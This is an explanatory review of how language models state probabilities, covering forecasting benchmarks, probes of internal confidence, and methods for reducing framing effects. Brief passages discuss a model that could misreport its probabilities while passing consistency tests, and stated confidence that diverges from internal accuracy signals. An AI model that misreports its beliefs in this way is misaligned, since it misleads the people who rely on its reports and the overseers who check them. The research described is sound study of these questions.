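Ding, Guo and Xu (2026), in *FIFA World Cup 2026 as a Contamination-Free Benchmark for LLM Forecasting Agents*, ruled out leaks by collecting forecasts about a day before each match. Four AI systems searched the web, gave probabilities for a win by either team or a draw, and placed a virtual bet of up to $100. The researchers compared the systems' probabilities with those implied by bookmakers' odds over all 104 matches. Their Brier score adds the squared errors for all three outcomes, so it is higher than the scores above. Giving each outcome a probability of one third would score 0.667.

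| Forecaster | Favourite's result right | Brier score | ECE | Return on bets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 66.4% | 0.4705 | 0.116 | −18.1% |
| ChatGPT (GPT-5.5) | 68.3% | 0.4729 | 0.111 | +8.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 65.4% | 0.4828 | 0.068 | +3.7% |
| Grok | 68.3% | 0.4706 | 0.097 | +10.3% |
| Bookmakers' odds | 68.3% | 0.4688 | not given | not given |

None of the systems had a better Brier score than the betting odds, but the differences are too small to support a firm conclusion from 104 matches. The systems' probabilities had correlations of between 0.97 and 0.99 with the odds, and all four systems gave the highest probability to the same result in 92% of the matches. All of Claude's explanations mentioned the betting market. Only 12% of Gemini's did, yet its probabilities were also close to the market's. Gemini may have used the same information about the teams as the market,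 or used the odds without mentioning them.

Gemini had the best calibration but the worst Brier score, the same pattern as in the invented table. All four systems were underconfident, meaning their favourites won more often than the stated probabilities implied. This was probably partly luck. Teams with about a 62% chance according to the odds won 78% of the time, so anyone who followed the odds would also have looked underconfident. With 104 matches, the share of correct favourites has a margin of error of about 9 percentage points either way. Combining the four systems' results doesn't reduce that margin much, because the systems nearly always agree.

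The systems differed more in their bets than in their forecasts. Claude backed something other than the market's favourite in 58% of its bets and lost money. Betting $100 on the favourite in every match would have earned $1,041, more than any system made. A single tournament is weak evidence about betting skill, but it shows that systems with nearly the same probabilities can bet very differently.

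### Comparisons with the best human forecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute's ForecastBench is the main ongoing comparison between AI systems and superforecasters. According to the research organisation Epoch AI, it combines questions from prediction markets with questions generated automatically from databases, such as economic statistics. It uses a scale from 0 to 100 called the Brier Index, on which always answering 50% scores 50. The published examples fit the formula 100 × (1 − √Brier score), so a Brier score of 0.04 becomes 80.

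When ForecastBench began in 2024, superforecasters were clearly ahead of AI systems. In October 2025 the best model still trailed them, with a Brier score of 0.101 against 0.081, according to *AI forecasting in 2026*. By July 2026 several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, meaning that the data didn't show a reliable difference, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems came from Cassi AI, and others came from xAI and Google DeepMind. The superforecasters' median still ranked first on the July leaderboard, with a score of 69.3, according to *AI reaches human superforecaster range* by Lightning Rod, which has its own entry in the benchmark.

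Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes the claim of parity. Its *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts all date from 2024, while AI systems keep improving and answer newer questions. ForecastBench adjusts its scores for the difficulty of the questions, but the adjustment is uncertain. The company's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that if enough systems enter, one will eventually match the human score by chance. The objection about old human forecasts is serious regardless of the company's commercial interest, and only new human forecasts on the current questions would settle it. Chance is a weaker explanation now that systems from several developers have reached the same level.

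Half of each overall score comes from market questions, on which forecasters see the market's price. *The copier line*, an analysis of 423,396 forecasts on such questions, calculates that submitting that price would score 70.93 on the Brier Index. Of 527 entries, 442 scored significantly lower. Cassi AI's system beat the price's score by 5.67 points and the superforecasters beat it by 4.67, but neither lead would remain statistically significant after allowing for the number of entries tested.

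A forecaster can also score well without adding any information to the market price. One test is whether combining its forecasts with market prices gives more accurate predictions than the prices alone. *Frontier LLMs Add Almost No Information Beyond the Market Price* (Vaticinus Research, 2026) used a method based on this idea and found that leading models contributed almost nothing in 25 rounds of ForecastBench. Superforecasters contributed much more, but that comparison rests on one round. The paper is also a preprint from a forecasting company, so other researchers need to check its results.

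In public forecasting tournaments, people and AI systems answer the same current questions. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) said that its professional forecasters were still ahead and projected that AI would overtake them by mid-2027. In September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, one of the platform's seasonal tournaments, for the first time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that other AI systems came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. Winning a single tournament takes luck as well as skill, but it is harder to explain by luck why AI systems took three of the top five places. Winning an open tournament still isn't the same as beating the professionals in Metaculus's projection, who are a selected group. In Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), a forecaster who works with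 the AI company Preseen calls such results closer to exhibition matches than to strict head-to-head contests.

The systems that do best in these contests search for evidence, and many combine several models. Preseen's system, for example, read election results in Amharic to answer a question about Ethiopia. The success of these systems therefore doesn't show that an ordinary chatbot's probabilities are equally reliable. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are about six months behind the specialised systems. It also reports that in an earlier test by the Forecasting Research Institute, AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. Experts at the institute expected gradual improvement but thought AI systems were still behind the best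 people on such questions.

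## Checks on stated probabilities when no outcome is available

If a model puts the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 3%, nobody can compare that number with the outcome for more than seventy years. If it states a probability that it is conscious, nobody may ever find out whether it is. Researchers can still test whether such probabilities are consistent with each other, but a model can pass those tests while being certain that Sydney is the capital of Australia. Researchers can also compare a stated probability with the model's decisions, its internal signals and its answers to other prompts.

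### Decisions that match the probability

Someone who gives rain a 10% chance and still carries an umbrella may have misreported the probability, or may strongly dislike getting wet. Decisions depend on preferences as well as probabilities, and nobody knows a language model's preferences. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*, propose a test that doesn't require knowing them. They gave models descriptions of patients and asked how likely each patient was to have a certain condition. In separate sessions, they asked the models to diagnose the condition, rule it out or defer.

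Suppose the stated probability contains everything the model used to judge whether a patient was ill. Someone who knows that probability should then learn nothing more about the patient's health from the model's choice. Let θ be 1 if the patient has the condition, *p* the stated probability and *a* the action. The requirement is

*P*(θ = 1 | *p*, *a*) = *P*(θ = 1 | *p*).

In an invented example of failure, a model gives each of 200 patients a 30% probability of having a condition, and 60 of them have it, so the probability is perfectly calibrated. The model then diagnoses the condition in 100 of the patients and rules it out in the other 100. If the probability reflected all the information the model used in its diagnoses, about 30 patients in each group would have the condition. Instead, 45 in the first group and 15 in the second have it, so the model must have used information that its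 probability left out. Predicting 0.30 for everyone gives a mean squared error of 0.21, while predicting 0.45 for the first group and 0.15 for the second gives 0.1875, or 11% less.

A model that states random numbers and makes random choices would also meet this requirement. Yamin and colleagues therefore also require that, as the stated probability rises, the model moves towards actions that make more sense if the patient is ill. They prove that a model meets both requirements exactly when a roughly rational decision maker who believed the stated probabilities could have behaved the same way.

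The researchers tested the AI models in four medical settings. Two came from real records, one on structural heart disease and one on diabetes. The other two came from probability models that a paediatrics expert had built, for children with a fever and for children who wouldn't stop crying. Each setting had 200 cases, and the AI models judged each case five times. The table shows how much prediction error fell when the researchers used the AI model's action as well as its stated probability to make the predictions.

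| Setting | GPT-5, minimal reasoning | GPT-5, high reasoning | DeepSeek R1 | Llama 4 Scout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 18.4% | 9.9% | 22.4% | 14.6% |
| Crying | 6.3% | 6.9% | −3.5% | 11.1% |
| Fever | −0.1% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 5.0% |
| Diabetes | 0.0% | 0.9% | 0.0% | about 30% |

In a separate statistical test, the action carried extra information in all 16 combinations. Yamin and colleagues describe the discrepancies as small for the strongest models. That description fits three of the settings but not heart disease, where even GPT-5 with high reasoning left out a noticeable amount of information.

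Recalibrating the probabilities didn't help, because it can't separate patients with the same stated probability. Rounding may explain part of the failure. If a model's internal estimates for two patients correspond to 27% and 33%, it may write 30% for both and still diagnose only the second. A user who sees only the stated probability then gets less information than the model used, though this involves no deception.

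The models' choices usually followed their stated probabilities. They moved clearly in the right direction in 9 of the 16 combinations, and in 6 others the data were consistent with either a rise or no change. Only Llama's choices about fever moved slightly the wrong way. Good results on decisions did not go with good coherence, as no model was consistently best at obeying the law of total probability.

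Yamin and colleagues point out that a sufficiently sophisticated model could misreport its probabilities and still pass both tests. Researchers also can't check the first requirement without knowing which patients were ill. For extinction by 2100, a researcher could either check only whether the model's decisions follow its stated probabilities, or test the model on questions with known answers and assume that it treats questions without known answers the same way.

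### Where a stated confidence comes from

*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* argues that a stated confidence is just more generated text. Researchers can examine this claim by studying a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that each of its layers produces at every token. Anyone can read and change these activations in an open model.

In *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026) studied Google's Gemma 3 27B on trivia questions. They considered whether the model computes its confidence only when prompted for it, by referring back to the question and answer, or computes it while answering, stores the result and retrieves it later.

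The main evidence concerns activations at the line break directly after the answer. Gemma reads from left to right, so it processes this line break before it reaches the request for a confidence rating. The researchers still changed the later rating by adding a pattern typical of high or low confidence to the activations there. The same change one token later had no effect. They also copied the line-break activations from a low-confidence answer to the same place after a high-confidence one. Gemma's stated confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. Copying activations between two high-confidence answers did not produce this drop.

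They then blocked connections between parts of the text. Blocking access to the question and answer from the position that produces the rating changed about 10% of ratings, no more than in a control test. Blocking that position's access to the line break changed up to about 21%. Most ratings stayed the same, perhaps because the researchers blocked only some layers at a time or because the information also reaches that position in other ways. Kumaran and colleagues therefore call retrieval the main mechanism, but not the only one. They found similar evidence in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a model that reasons before answering.

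The stored signal also contains more than the answer's token probabilities. Six measures based on those probabilities explained 10% of the variation in Gemma's stated confidence, while the activations at the line break explained 38%. The stated confidence is generated text, as the position paper argues, but it depends on an evaluation made before the request. That evaluation can still be wrong, and Gemma's stated confidence ranked right answers above wrong ones only moderately well (AUROC 0.71).

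### Two directions inside the model

Activations at one token can be treated as a point in a space with thousands of dimensions. A probe is a simple statistical model that predicts a quantity from that point, often by finding a direction along which the quantity rises. In *Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models*, Miao and Ungar (2026) used probes to compare how often models were right with how confident they said they were.

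One study measured how often each of three open models, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, answered a question correctly over 50 attempts. One probe predicted this success rate from activations at the end of the prompt, before the model began to answer. For Qwen 2.5 7B, the predictions correlated with the actual rates at 0.80. Another probe used a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating and predicted the number the model would state.

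The two probes used nearly perpendicular directions. The cosine of the angle between them stayed below 0.04, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means perpendicular ones. Miao and Ungar conclude that the models contain good information about their own accuracy but do not use it when they state a confidence.

Perpendicular directions alone don't establish this, because almost any two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular. Two probes can also use different directions and still make similar predictions, if the activations along both rise and fall together. Miao and Ungar therefore compared ten directions for each quantity. The average angle between the two sets was 76° to 80°, depending on the layer, compared with about 79° for random sets.

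Another measurement by Miao and Ungar suggests a connection between confidence and accuracy that depends on the prompt. They subtracted the average activations for low-confidence cases from those for high-confidence cases, and did the same for accuracy. The cosine between the two differences reached 0.26 when the prompt asked only for a confidence rating, and fell as low as −0.63 when it asked for a rating and a solution. Miao and Ungar attribute the reversal to interference from reasoning. The instruction to do both tasks is a more likely cause, because the combined prompt asks for the rating first and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning.

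Other researchers have found the same gap between internal signals and stated numbers. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports that Gemma 3 4B gave near-maximum confidence to 98% of its trivia answers. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance, compared with 0.805 for a probe. The gap was smaller in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), where a probe had a lower expected calibration error than the stated probabilities (0.044 against 0.093), but both had an AUROC of about 0.76. Since the stated probabilities ranked the forecasts about as well as the probe did, recalibrating them might have closed the gap without a probe.

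### What a probe can show about belief

The probe's number may not measure the model's own confidence. The researcher trains the probe on correct answers, and the model may not use the pattern that the probe finds. For example, if a model is usually wrong about small towns, a probe could learn to recognise questions about small towns and predict errors accurately, even if nothing in the model represents those answers as doubtful.

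Kumaran and colleagues found that probes could predict Gemma's confidence from the activations at the token after the line break, but changing those activations had no effect on its rating, so the model didn't seem to use that information. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the output changes.

Questions without outcomes add a further problem, because they have no known answers to train a probe on. A researcher can train the probe on trivia, such as the lengths of rivers, and apply it to a forecast for 2100, but cannot check whether the pattern that predicts errors on trivia also predicts errors in the forecast.

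### Beliefs that survive other beliefs

A model can strongly support a claim when it considers the claim alone, but not when it also considers something else it finds plausible. *Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026) gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly but hasn't ruled out "Oslo is in Sweden", so its belief about Oslo is more fragile than its belief about Paris.

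The stability of a belief P can be defined as the share of the other statements *x* that the model doesn't reject for which the probability of P given *x* stays above a threshold. Suppose there are ten other statements that the model doesn't reject. If the probability of "Oslo is in Norway" falls below the threshold given two of them, that belief has a stability of 0.8.

The researchers used a probe that classifies statements as true, false or neither. They took the model's beliefs to be the statements that the probe classified as true, and set the threshold at the lowest "true" score among those statements. To estimate the probability of P given *x*, they applied a probe to the activations for the text "Given *x*, P". In a typical model, the average stability was 0.88 for city locations, 0.74 for word definitions and 0.71 for the uses of medicines.

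This measure helps predict how much a model's beliefs will move when they are challenged in conversation. Dies and colleagues repeatedly challenged models on beliefs that had the same probability but different stability. The less stable beliefs moved more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject. A belief's probability alone explained less than half of the variation in its stability.

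A stable belief can be false. The threshold and the probabilities also all come from probes, so the limits of probes apply here too. The 12 models tended to have the same unusually fragile beliefs, which could reflect the statements or the shared measurement method.

### Claude's estimate that it is conscious

In February 2026 Anthropic published a system card (a report on a new model's tests) for Claude Opus 4.6. According to the chapter on the model's possible welfare, the model put the chance that it is conscious at 15% to 20% under "a variety of prompting conditions", but added that it wasn't sure where this number came from or whether it was sound.

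The passage doesn't list the conditions. The figure comes from an automated investigation described in an earlier chapter of the card. Twenty AI agents investigated Claude in parallel and recorded their findings in a shared file. Another model then proposed twenty new lines of inquiry, which twenty more agents pursued. This cycle ran about fifty times, for roughly 1,000 investigations. In the card's main audit, such agents could write the model's instructions, play the user and supply earlier replies in the model's name, so the prompts may have differed in any of these ways.

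This method is good for finding surprising behaviour, but it isn't a controlled test of wording. Agents could read what earlier agents had found, and one that had read "15-20%" might have asked a leading question. The passage also doesn't give the share of answers outside that range, or mention any format other than a percentage. The format could affect the answers a great deal, as it may have in the public survey on extinction risk.

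Anthropic's July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5 reports that the model gives a higher probability than earlier models to its own moral patienthood, which means having interests that matter morally. It also reports that the model often notes that it can't introspect reliably. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (thezvi), in *Claude Opus 5*, gives the figures as 41% for Opus 5 and 24% for Claude Mythos. He reports that Anthropic attributes the higher figure to Opus 5's view that it might deserve moral consideration even without being conscious. The 41% therefore doesn't show that Claude's estimate of its own consciousness has doubled.

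Opus 5's estimate also fell to between 15% and 35% when it had access to a draft of the system card and extensive internal documents. The documents may have contained relevant evidence, so the change isn't necessarily a fault, but they may also have indicated what kind of answer Anthropic expected.

Other prompts have produced much larger changes in what models write about themselves. In *Large Language Models Report Subjective Experience Under Self-Referential Processing* (2025), researchers told GPT, Claude and Gemini models to focus on their own cognitive activity, and the models then described subjective experiences in the first person. After comparable control prompts, including one that introduced ideas about consciousness directly, the models almost always denied having such experiences. The researchers say these reports aren't direct evidence of consciousness.

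They also suppressed features associated with deception inside the open model Llama 3.3 70B, and it claimed more often to have experiences. The model's denials may be an act it learned in training, or the suppression may have changed what it treats as true about itself, or made it write more like the people in its training data, who nearly all describe themselves as conscious. These experiments used earlier models and counted claims instead of asking for probabilities, so they don't contradict the figure for Opus 4.6, but they show that an answer that is stable across one set of prompts may change completely under another.

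If Claude's 15% to 20% is stable across prompts, it may be a judgment: the model weighs the same arguments about machine consciousness each time and reaches a similar conclusion. It may also be a trained way of speaking. When Anthropic traced hedged statements about experience by a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, it often found training data about the model's character, including data on uncertainty about its consciousness. Such training could produce the same cautious number after almost any prompt, and so could a published estimate that the model had learned to repeat.

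Stability isn't enough to tell judgment from a trained way of speaking, because both would be expected to produce it. If someone considers the two explanations equally likely, and thinks a stable number has a 90% chance of appearing under either one, seeing a stable number should leave them equally likely. Stability could even count against judgment. If the prompts contained different arguments about consciousness, a model that weighed them should have changed its number. If that made a stable number only 60% likely under judgment, but still 90% likely under a trained way of speaking, the odds would shift to 3 to 2 in favour of the latter.

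The two explanations can overlap, since all of a model's answers depend on its training, even correct ones such as "Canberra" for the capital of Australia. If the number reflects a judgment, it should depend on reasons that bear on consciousness. A researcher could test this by giving the model strong arguments on each side, asking for its probability under several theories of consciousness, and checking whether the answers change as those theories imply. The researcher could also ask the same questions about a pocket calculator to check whether the model answers 15% whatever the subject. Good results would be evidence that the number reflects a judgment, but the judgment could still be wrong.

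A higher stated probability would be just as hard to check. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic CEO Isn't Sure About Claude AI Consciousness* reports that the columnist Ross Douthat asked Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, whether he would believe a model that gave itself a 72% chance of being conscious. Amodei called the question "really hard" and didn't commit to an answer. Researchers can't check such a number by training a probe to detect consciousness, because they would first need a set of AI systems that they already knew to be conscious or not.

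## Asking and combining answers so that framing matters less

Anyone can ask Claude in several ways how likely it is to be conscious and see how much the answer changes, even though nobody can check the answer against an outcome. People who can't retrain a model can also rewrite their question in a standard form, adjust the answers afterwards, or keep distracting information out of the prompt. Each remedy removes only some of the effects of framing.

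### Asking every version and averaging

Counterbalancing means asking every version of a question equally often. Suppose a program needs the chance of rain in Canberra tomorrow. It can ask how likely rain is or how likely dry weather is, mention either outcome first ("rain or dry weather", "dry weather or rain"), and use three wordings ("How likely is", "What is the probability of" and "Estimate the chance of"). That makes 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 prompts, each of which needs its own session. The program then subtracts each answer about dry weather from 1, so that all twelve answers are probabilities of rain. The numbers below are invented.

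| Question asks about | Mentioned first | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rain | Rain | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| Rain | Dry weather | 0.70 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| Dry weather | Rain | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.60 |
| Dry weather | Dry weather | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 |

The average of all twelve answers is 0.65. The design also measures each effect separately. The answers average 0.675 when rain comes first in the prompt and 0.625 when dry weather does, an order effect of 5 percentage points. They average 0.725 for questions about rain and 0.575 for questions about dry weather, a difference of 15 points. Before being subtracted from 1, the answers about dry weather averaged 0.425, so the averages for rain and dry weather added up to 1.15.

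Some researchers average the answers in log-odds and convert the result back to a probability. For these twelve answers, that gives 0.656, so the choice of average hardly matters, but it matters more for rare events. Answers of 0.01 and 0.10 have an ordinary average of 0.055 but a log-odds average of 0.032, because a tenfold difference between small probabilities is large on the log-odds scale.

Averaging log-odds has two practical problems. An answer of 0 has log-odds of minus infinity, so the program must replace it with a small number, and the result depends on that number. If three answers are 0.20 and a fourth is 0, replacing the 0 with 0.005 gives an average of 0.086, while replacing it with 0.0001 gives 0.034. Averaging log-odds can also make coherent answers incoherent when there are more than two outcomes. Suppose the probabilities of no rain, light rain and heavy rain are 0.6, 0.3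 and 0.1 in answer to one version of the question, and 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5 in answer to another. Both sets add up to 1, and so do their ordinary averages, but their log-odds averages add up to 0.93.

Neither kind of average can remove an error that all the versions share. If answers to different wordings scatter with standard deviation *s* around a value that is itself wrong by *b*, the average of *n* answers is typically wrong by

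√(*b*² + *s*²/*n*).

Using more wordings reduces rewording noise but not persistent incoherence. Based on Potash's estimates of both, the typical gap between a direct answer and the figure implied by related answers would be about 0.54 in log-odds for GLM 5.3 and 0.57 for Gemini 3.8 Flash with one wording. With twelve wordings, it would fall to about 0.19 for GLM but only to 0.32 for Gemini, and no number of wordings would bring Gemini's below 0.28. These figures assume that the noise is independent across wordings, and Potash's estimates for both models are uncertain.

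All twelve versions would share an error such as a pull towards 50%, like the one Costello and Watts described in people. Two biases can also hide each other. Huang found recent models that looked unbiased on balanced yes/no questions but still tended to affirm the claim in the question.

A model such as GPT-OSS-120B usually repeats its answer exactly when given the same prompt again, so sending one prompt twelve times does not replace sending twelve versions. The full design requires twelve calls per question. A researcher with a thousand questions can avoid most of those calls by assigning one version to each question at random, as in a split-ballot survey. This measures the average effect of each change, but each answer is still biased by the version used to ask the question.

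### Stating the question in a standard form

A program can also rewrite every question in the same form before the model sees it. The best evidence for this comes from research on advice rather than stated probabilities. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses 240 scenarios about decisions in health, finance, education or careers, and law. In one, a user considers putting $8,000 of $20,000 in savings into a friend's startup. One version of the prompt gives a 60% chance that this will lead to a positive financial outcome, and another gives a 40% chance that it won't. Seven models recommended "yes", "no" or "uncertain" in separate sessions.

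The recommendation differed between the two versions in 32.4% of the comparisons, ranging from 21.6% for Qwen3-VL to 63.3% for GPT-4o-mini. Only 0.6% were reversals between "yes" and "no". In the most common change, the recommendation was "uncertain" when the prompt gave the chance of success and "no" when it gave the chance of failure. A test that counted only reversals would have missed nearly all of the effect.

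Zhang and colleagues then tried two remedies on three of the models, using 32 scenarios rewritten in conversational language. One told the models to identify the probabilities of a positive outcome and of no positive outcome, and to base their advice on both, however the user had phrased the outcome. The other replaced the user's sentence with a standard one saying that the probability of a positive outcome is 60% and the probability of no positive outcome is 40%.

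| Prompt | Recommendation changed | Average change in stated confidence (scale of 1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| One probability, no remedy | 34.2% | 0.48 |
| One probability, with the instruction | 22.8% | 0.40 |
| Both probabilities in a standard sentence | 6.7% | 0.15 |

The design almost guarantees the low rate of differing recommendations in the last row, because the rewriting turns both versions into the same sentence and the models answer one prompt twice. When Zhang and colleagues repeated an unchanged conversational prompt, the recommendations differed 7.1% of the time, which is about the same rate. The standard sentence therefore removed the difference in framing without making the models less sensitive to framing.

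That is still useful, because it doesn't depend on the model following instructions. But the rewriting has to be correct. If the chance of full recovery is 60%, the remaining 40% includes partial recovery, so a program that wrote "a 40% chance of dying" would change the facts as well as the frame. The standard sentence also puts the good outcome first, and reversing the order might lead to different advice.

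Instructions to be objective can even make framing matter more. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Framing Matters*, rewrote moral, medical, legal and family dilemmas to emphasise different values, time horizons or vivid details. They tested three open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. Asking these models to evaluate the options objectively, or to reason before deciding, made their decisions change more often between versions. The instruction that Zhang and colleagues used may have worked better because it described a definite procedure, to find two numbers and use them, or because Zhang's group tested mostly larger models. The comparison can't show which difference mattered.

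A standard form for probability reports would ask for the chance of rain and the chance of no rain in one answer. The two numbers would usually add up to 1. But if the stated chance of rain depends on which outcome comes first, the standard form only determines which number the user sees.

### Asking for several estimates at once

People can sometimes improve an estimate by guessing again and averaging the guesses, which psychologists call the crowd within. In *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*, Jhang (2026) tested whether a similar method works for language models. The study had 31,672 planned evaluations across all its stages. The main experiment used six configurations: GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5, GPT-OSS-120B, Qwen3-8B, and Gemini 3.8 Flash with low and high reasoning.

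Each model gave either a single number or five estimates with weights that added up to 1. In one item, Tomasz spends his weekends hiking with a camera and a bird guide, and the question is how likely he is to drive a long-haul truck and belong to a birdwatching club. GPT-6.1 Sol answered 2% when asked for one number. When asked for five, it gave 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 3% and 5%, with weights of 0.15, 0.30, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.10. Their weighted average is 1.925%. The five estimates come from one response, in which each depends on those before it, unlike a person's guesses on different days.

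Before collecting the main data, Jhang registered 45 tests and the smallest effect that would matter in practice for each. Eleven found an effect in a definite direction. Only one effect was clearly larger than the smallest that would matter, and it was an increase in error. In that test, Jhang told the model which outcome had occurred and then asked how likely it was, so the right answer was 100%. Asking for five estimates raised GPT-OSS-120B's average error by 10.7 percentage points. Since no estimate can exceed 100%, any spread among the five pulls their average down, which may explain part of the increase. But Claude Sonnet 5.5's error fell by 4.2 points in the same test.

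The results on anchoring, the pull of a number that someone has just seen, also differed between models. The prompts asked for factual quantities after showing a number 1.5 times too high or too low. In one condition, they described it as the output of an unrelated random-number generator. Jhang measured the pull as

[ln(estimate after high number) − ln(estimate after low number)] / [ln(high number) − ln(low number)],

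which is 0 if the number has no effect and 1 if the estimate moves all the way with it. For example, if the true value is 100, the numbers shown are 150 and 67, and the estimates are 110 and 90, the pull is about 0.25. Asking for five estimates reduced Qwen3-8B's pull from 0.95 to 0.34 but raised GPT-OSS-120B's from 0.04 to 0.20. These comparisons weren't among the confirmed results. GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5 were hardly affected by the random numbers in the first place.

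The models' single answers to the base-rate problems were already nearly exact, so there was little to improve. In a typical problem, a condition affects 1% of cases, and a test detects 90% of affected cases but also gives a false alarm in 10% of the others. A positive result then means an 8.3% chance of the condition, but people often give a much higher number because they neglect the 1%. Asking for five estimates raised the average error by about 1.0 point for Claude Sonnet 5.5 and 0.6 for Qwen3-8B, and lowered it slightly for GPT-6.1 Sol.

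A separate, preregistered follow-up tested how framing affects the answers of four models (Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 26B, Nemotron 3.5 Super and Spark X2.6) to probability questions that have a right answer. For example, suppose 60% of people are in group A, where half succeed, and 40% are in group B, where 40% succeed. The overall chance of success is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.46. Another version gives the failure rates, 50% and 60%, but still asks for the chance of success. The framing gap is the difference between a model's answers to the two versions. The follow-up also included probability problems that required the model to update on evidence.

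| How the model had to answer | Error on evidence problems | Error on framing problems | Framing gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| One number | 5.05 | 7.89 | 9.22 |
| Step-by-step arithmetic | 0.76 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Several estimates, no weights | 7.75 | 0.08 | 0.16 |
| Several estimates with weights | 10.51 | 2.13 | 4.04 |

All the figures are averages in percentage points. Asking for weights raised the three measures by 2.75, 2.05 and 3.88 points compared with asking for estimates alone. When Jhang averaged the estimates from the last row with and without their weights, the results differed by less than 0.1 points, so the harm must have come from the request for weights changing the estimates that the models produced.

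Both kinds of multiple estimate had smaller framing errors than the single number, but this result depends heavily on one model. With weights, Gemma's framing error was 31.5 points lower than with a single number. Without Gemma, the average framing error was 2.8 points higher with weights, instead of 5.8 points lower. Step-by-step arithmetic did best on every measure because these problems contain all the numbers needed for the answer. The advice to calculate won't carry over directly to questions that lack those numbers, such as one about next year's election.

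Other changes produced tidier answers without making them more accurate. When asked for five weighted estimates in any order, Nemotron put everything on one line 79% of the time. Asking it for a single estimate first and then five in ascending order reduced that to 7%. But Jhang also tested these two changes separately, and neither reliably reduced the average error across the four models. When the answer scale ran from 0 to 100, 31% of the models' responses to problems stated in percentages repeated a number from the question. On scales from 0 to 13 or 0 to 15, less than 2% did, but the average error rose by 6.8 points.

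That result limits the case for Dai and Wang's scale from 0 to 20. They tested it on models' confidence in their own answers, and a coarse scale may suit such imprecise judgements. Jhang asked for probabilities that can be calculated exactly, and converting 8.3% to a scale from 0 to 13 gives the model another chance to make a mistake.

### Repairing the answers afterwards

If a model's probabilities for three exclusive outcomes add up to 120%, a program can rescale them by dividing each by 1.2. Jhang compared rescaling with telling the model to make its numbers add up to 100%. The four follow-up models gave probabilities for three options, exactly one of which was true. With the instruction, their totals still averaged 102.6%, and the average error after rescaling was 8.67 percentage points. Without the instruction, the average error after rescaling was 7.40 points. Asking about each option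 in a separate call gave an error of 6.96 points, which wasn't reliably better than 7.40. None of these changes reliably helped the models give the highest probability to the right option.

Rescaling is only one way to reach a coherent set. Suppose the three answers are 0.70, 0.45 and 0.05. Dividing each by their sum, 1.2, gives 0.583, 0.375 and 0.042. The coherent set with the smallest squared distance from the original answers is 0.625, 0.375 and 0. By the dominance argument, this set has a lower total squared error than the original whichever outcome occurs. If the third outcome occurs, for example, the total falls from 1.60 to 1.53. But this set lowers the third outcome's probability from 5% to 0, which brings an infinite penalty under a logarithmic score if that outcome occurs. It would also be unwise to rely on that 0 when deciding whether to insure against the outcome.

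Researchers developed these repairs for groups of human forecasters. In *Aggregating Disparate Estimates of Chance* (2006), Daniel Osherson and Moshe Vardi studied experts who judge overlapping sets of simple and compound events. For example, one expert might estimate the chance of a recession and another might estimate the chance of both a recession and a change of government. The combined estimates will usually be incoherent, so Osherson and Vardi looked for the coherent set closest to the original estimates. In *Aggregating Probabilistic Forecasts from Incoherent and Abstaining Experts* (2008), Joel Predd, Osherson and two colleagues made this search more practical by enforcing coherence within small groups of related events. Their method also allows experts to skip questions. It performed well against other ways of combining real forecasts.

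The human results may not transfer fully to a single model. Two experts often know different things, so reconciling their answers combines information and removes contradictions. One model's answers about related events come from the same training, so a mistake in that training may affect all of them.

Paleka and colleagues used their logarithmic measure to repair the answers one 2024 model, GPT-4o mini, gave to related questions. For two wordings of one question, the repaired answer is the average of the two original answers in log-odds. They then repeated the repair on the repaired answers, for up to four rounds. For the law of total probability, they instead used up to four different related questions. The table compares the unrepaired forecaster with the most heavily repaired version for each rule. The "both" rule limits the probability that two events happen together.

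| Rule used for the repair | Failures on that rule | Failures on the "both" rule | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repair | | 20% | 0.185 |
| A claim and its negation | from 43% to 9% | 65% | 0.201 |
| Rewordings | from 27% to 3% | 12% | 0.175 |
| Law of total probability | from 27% to 20% | 5% | 0.173 |

Repairing the answers to claims and their negations made the forecasts worse, and failures on the "both" rule more than tripled. The model may handle negated questions less well than plain ones, especially when they negate a compound event ("Will it not be the case that both…?"). If so, the repair would pull good answers towards bad ones, because it gives both equal weight. The other two repairs slightly improved the Brier score, though Paleka and colleagues don't regard the gains as reliable. On this evidence, averaging over rewordings is less risky, since the same model answers essentially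 the same question each time.

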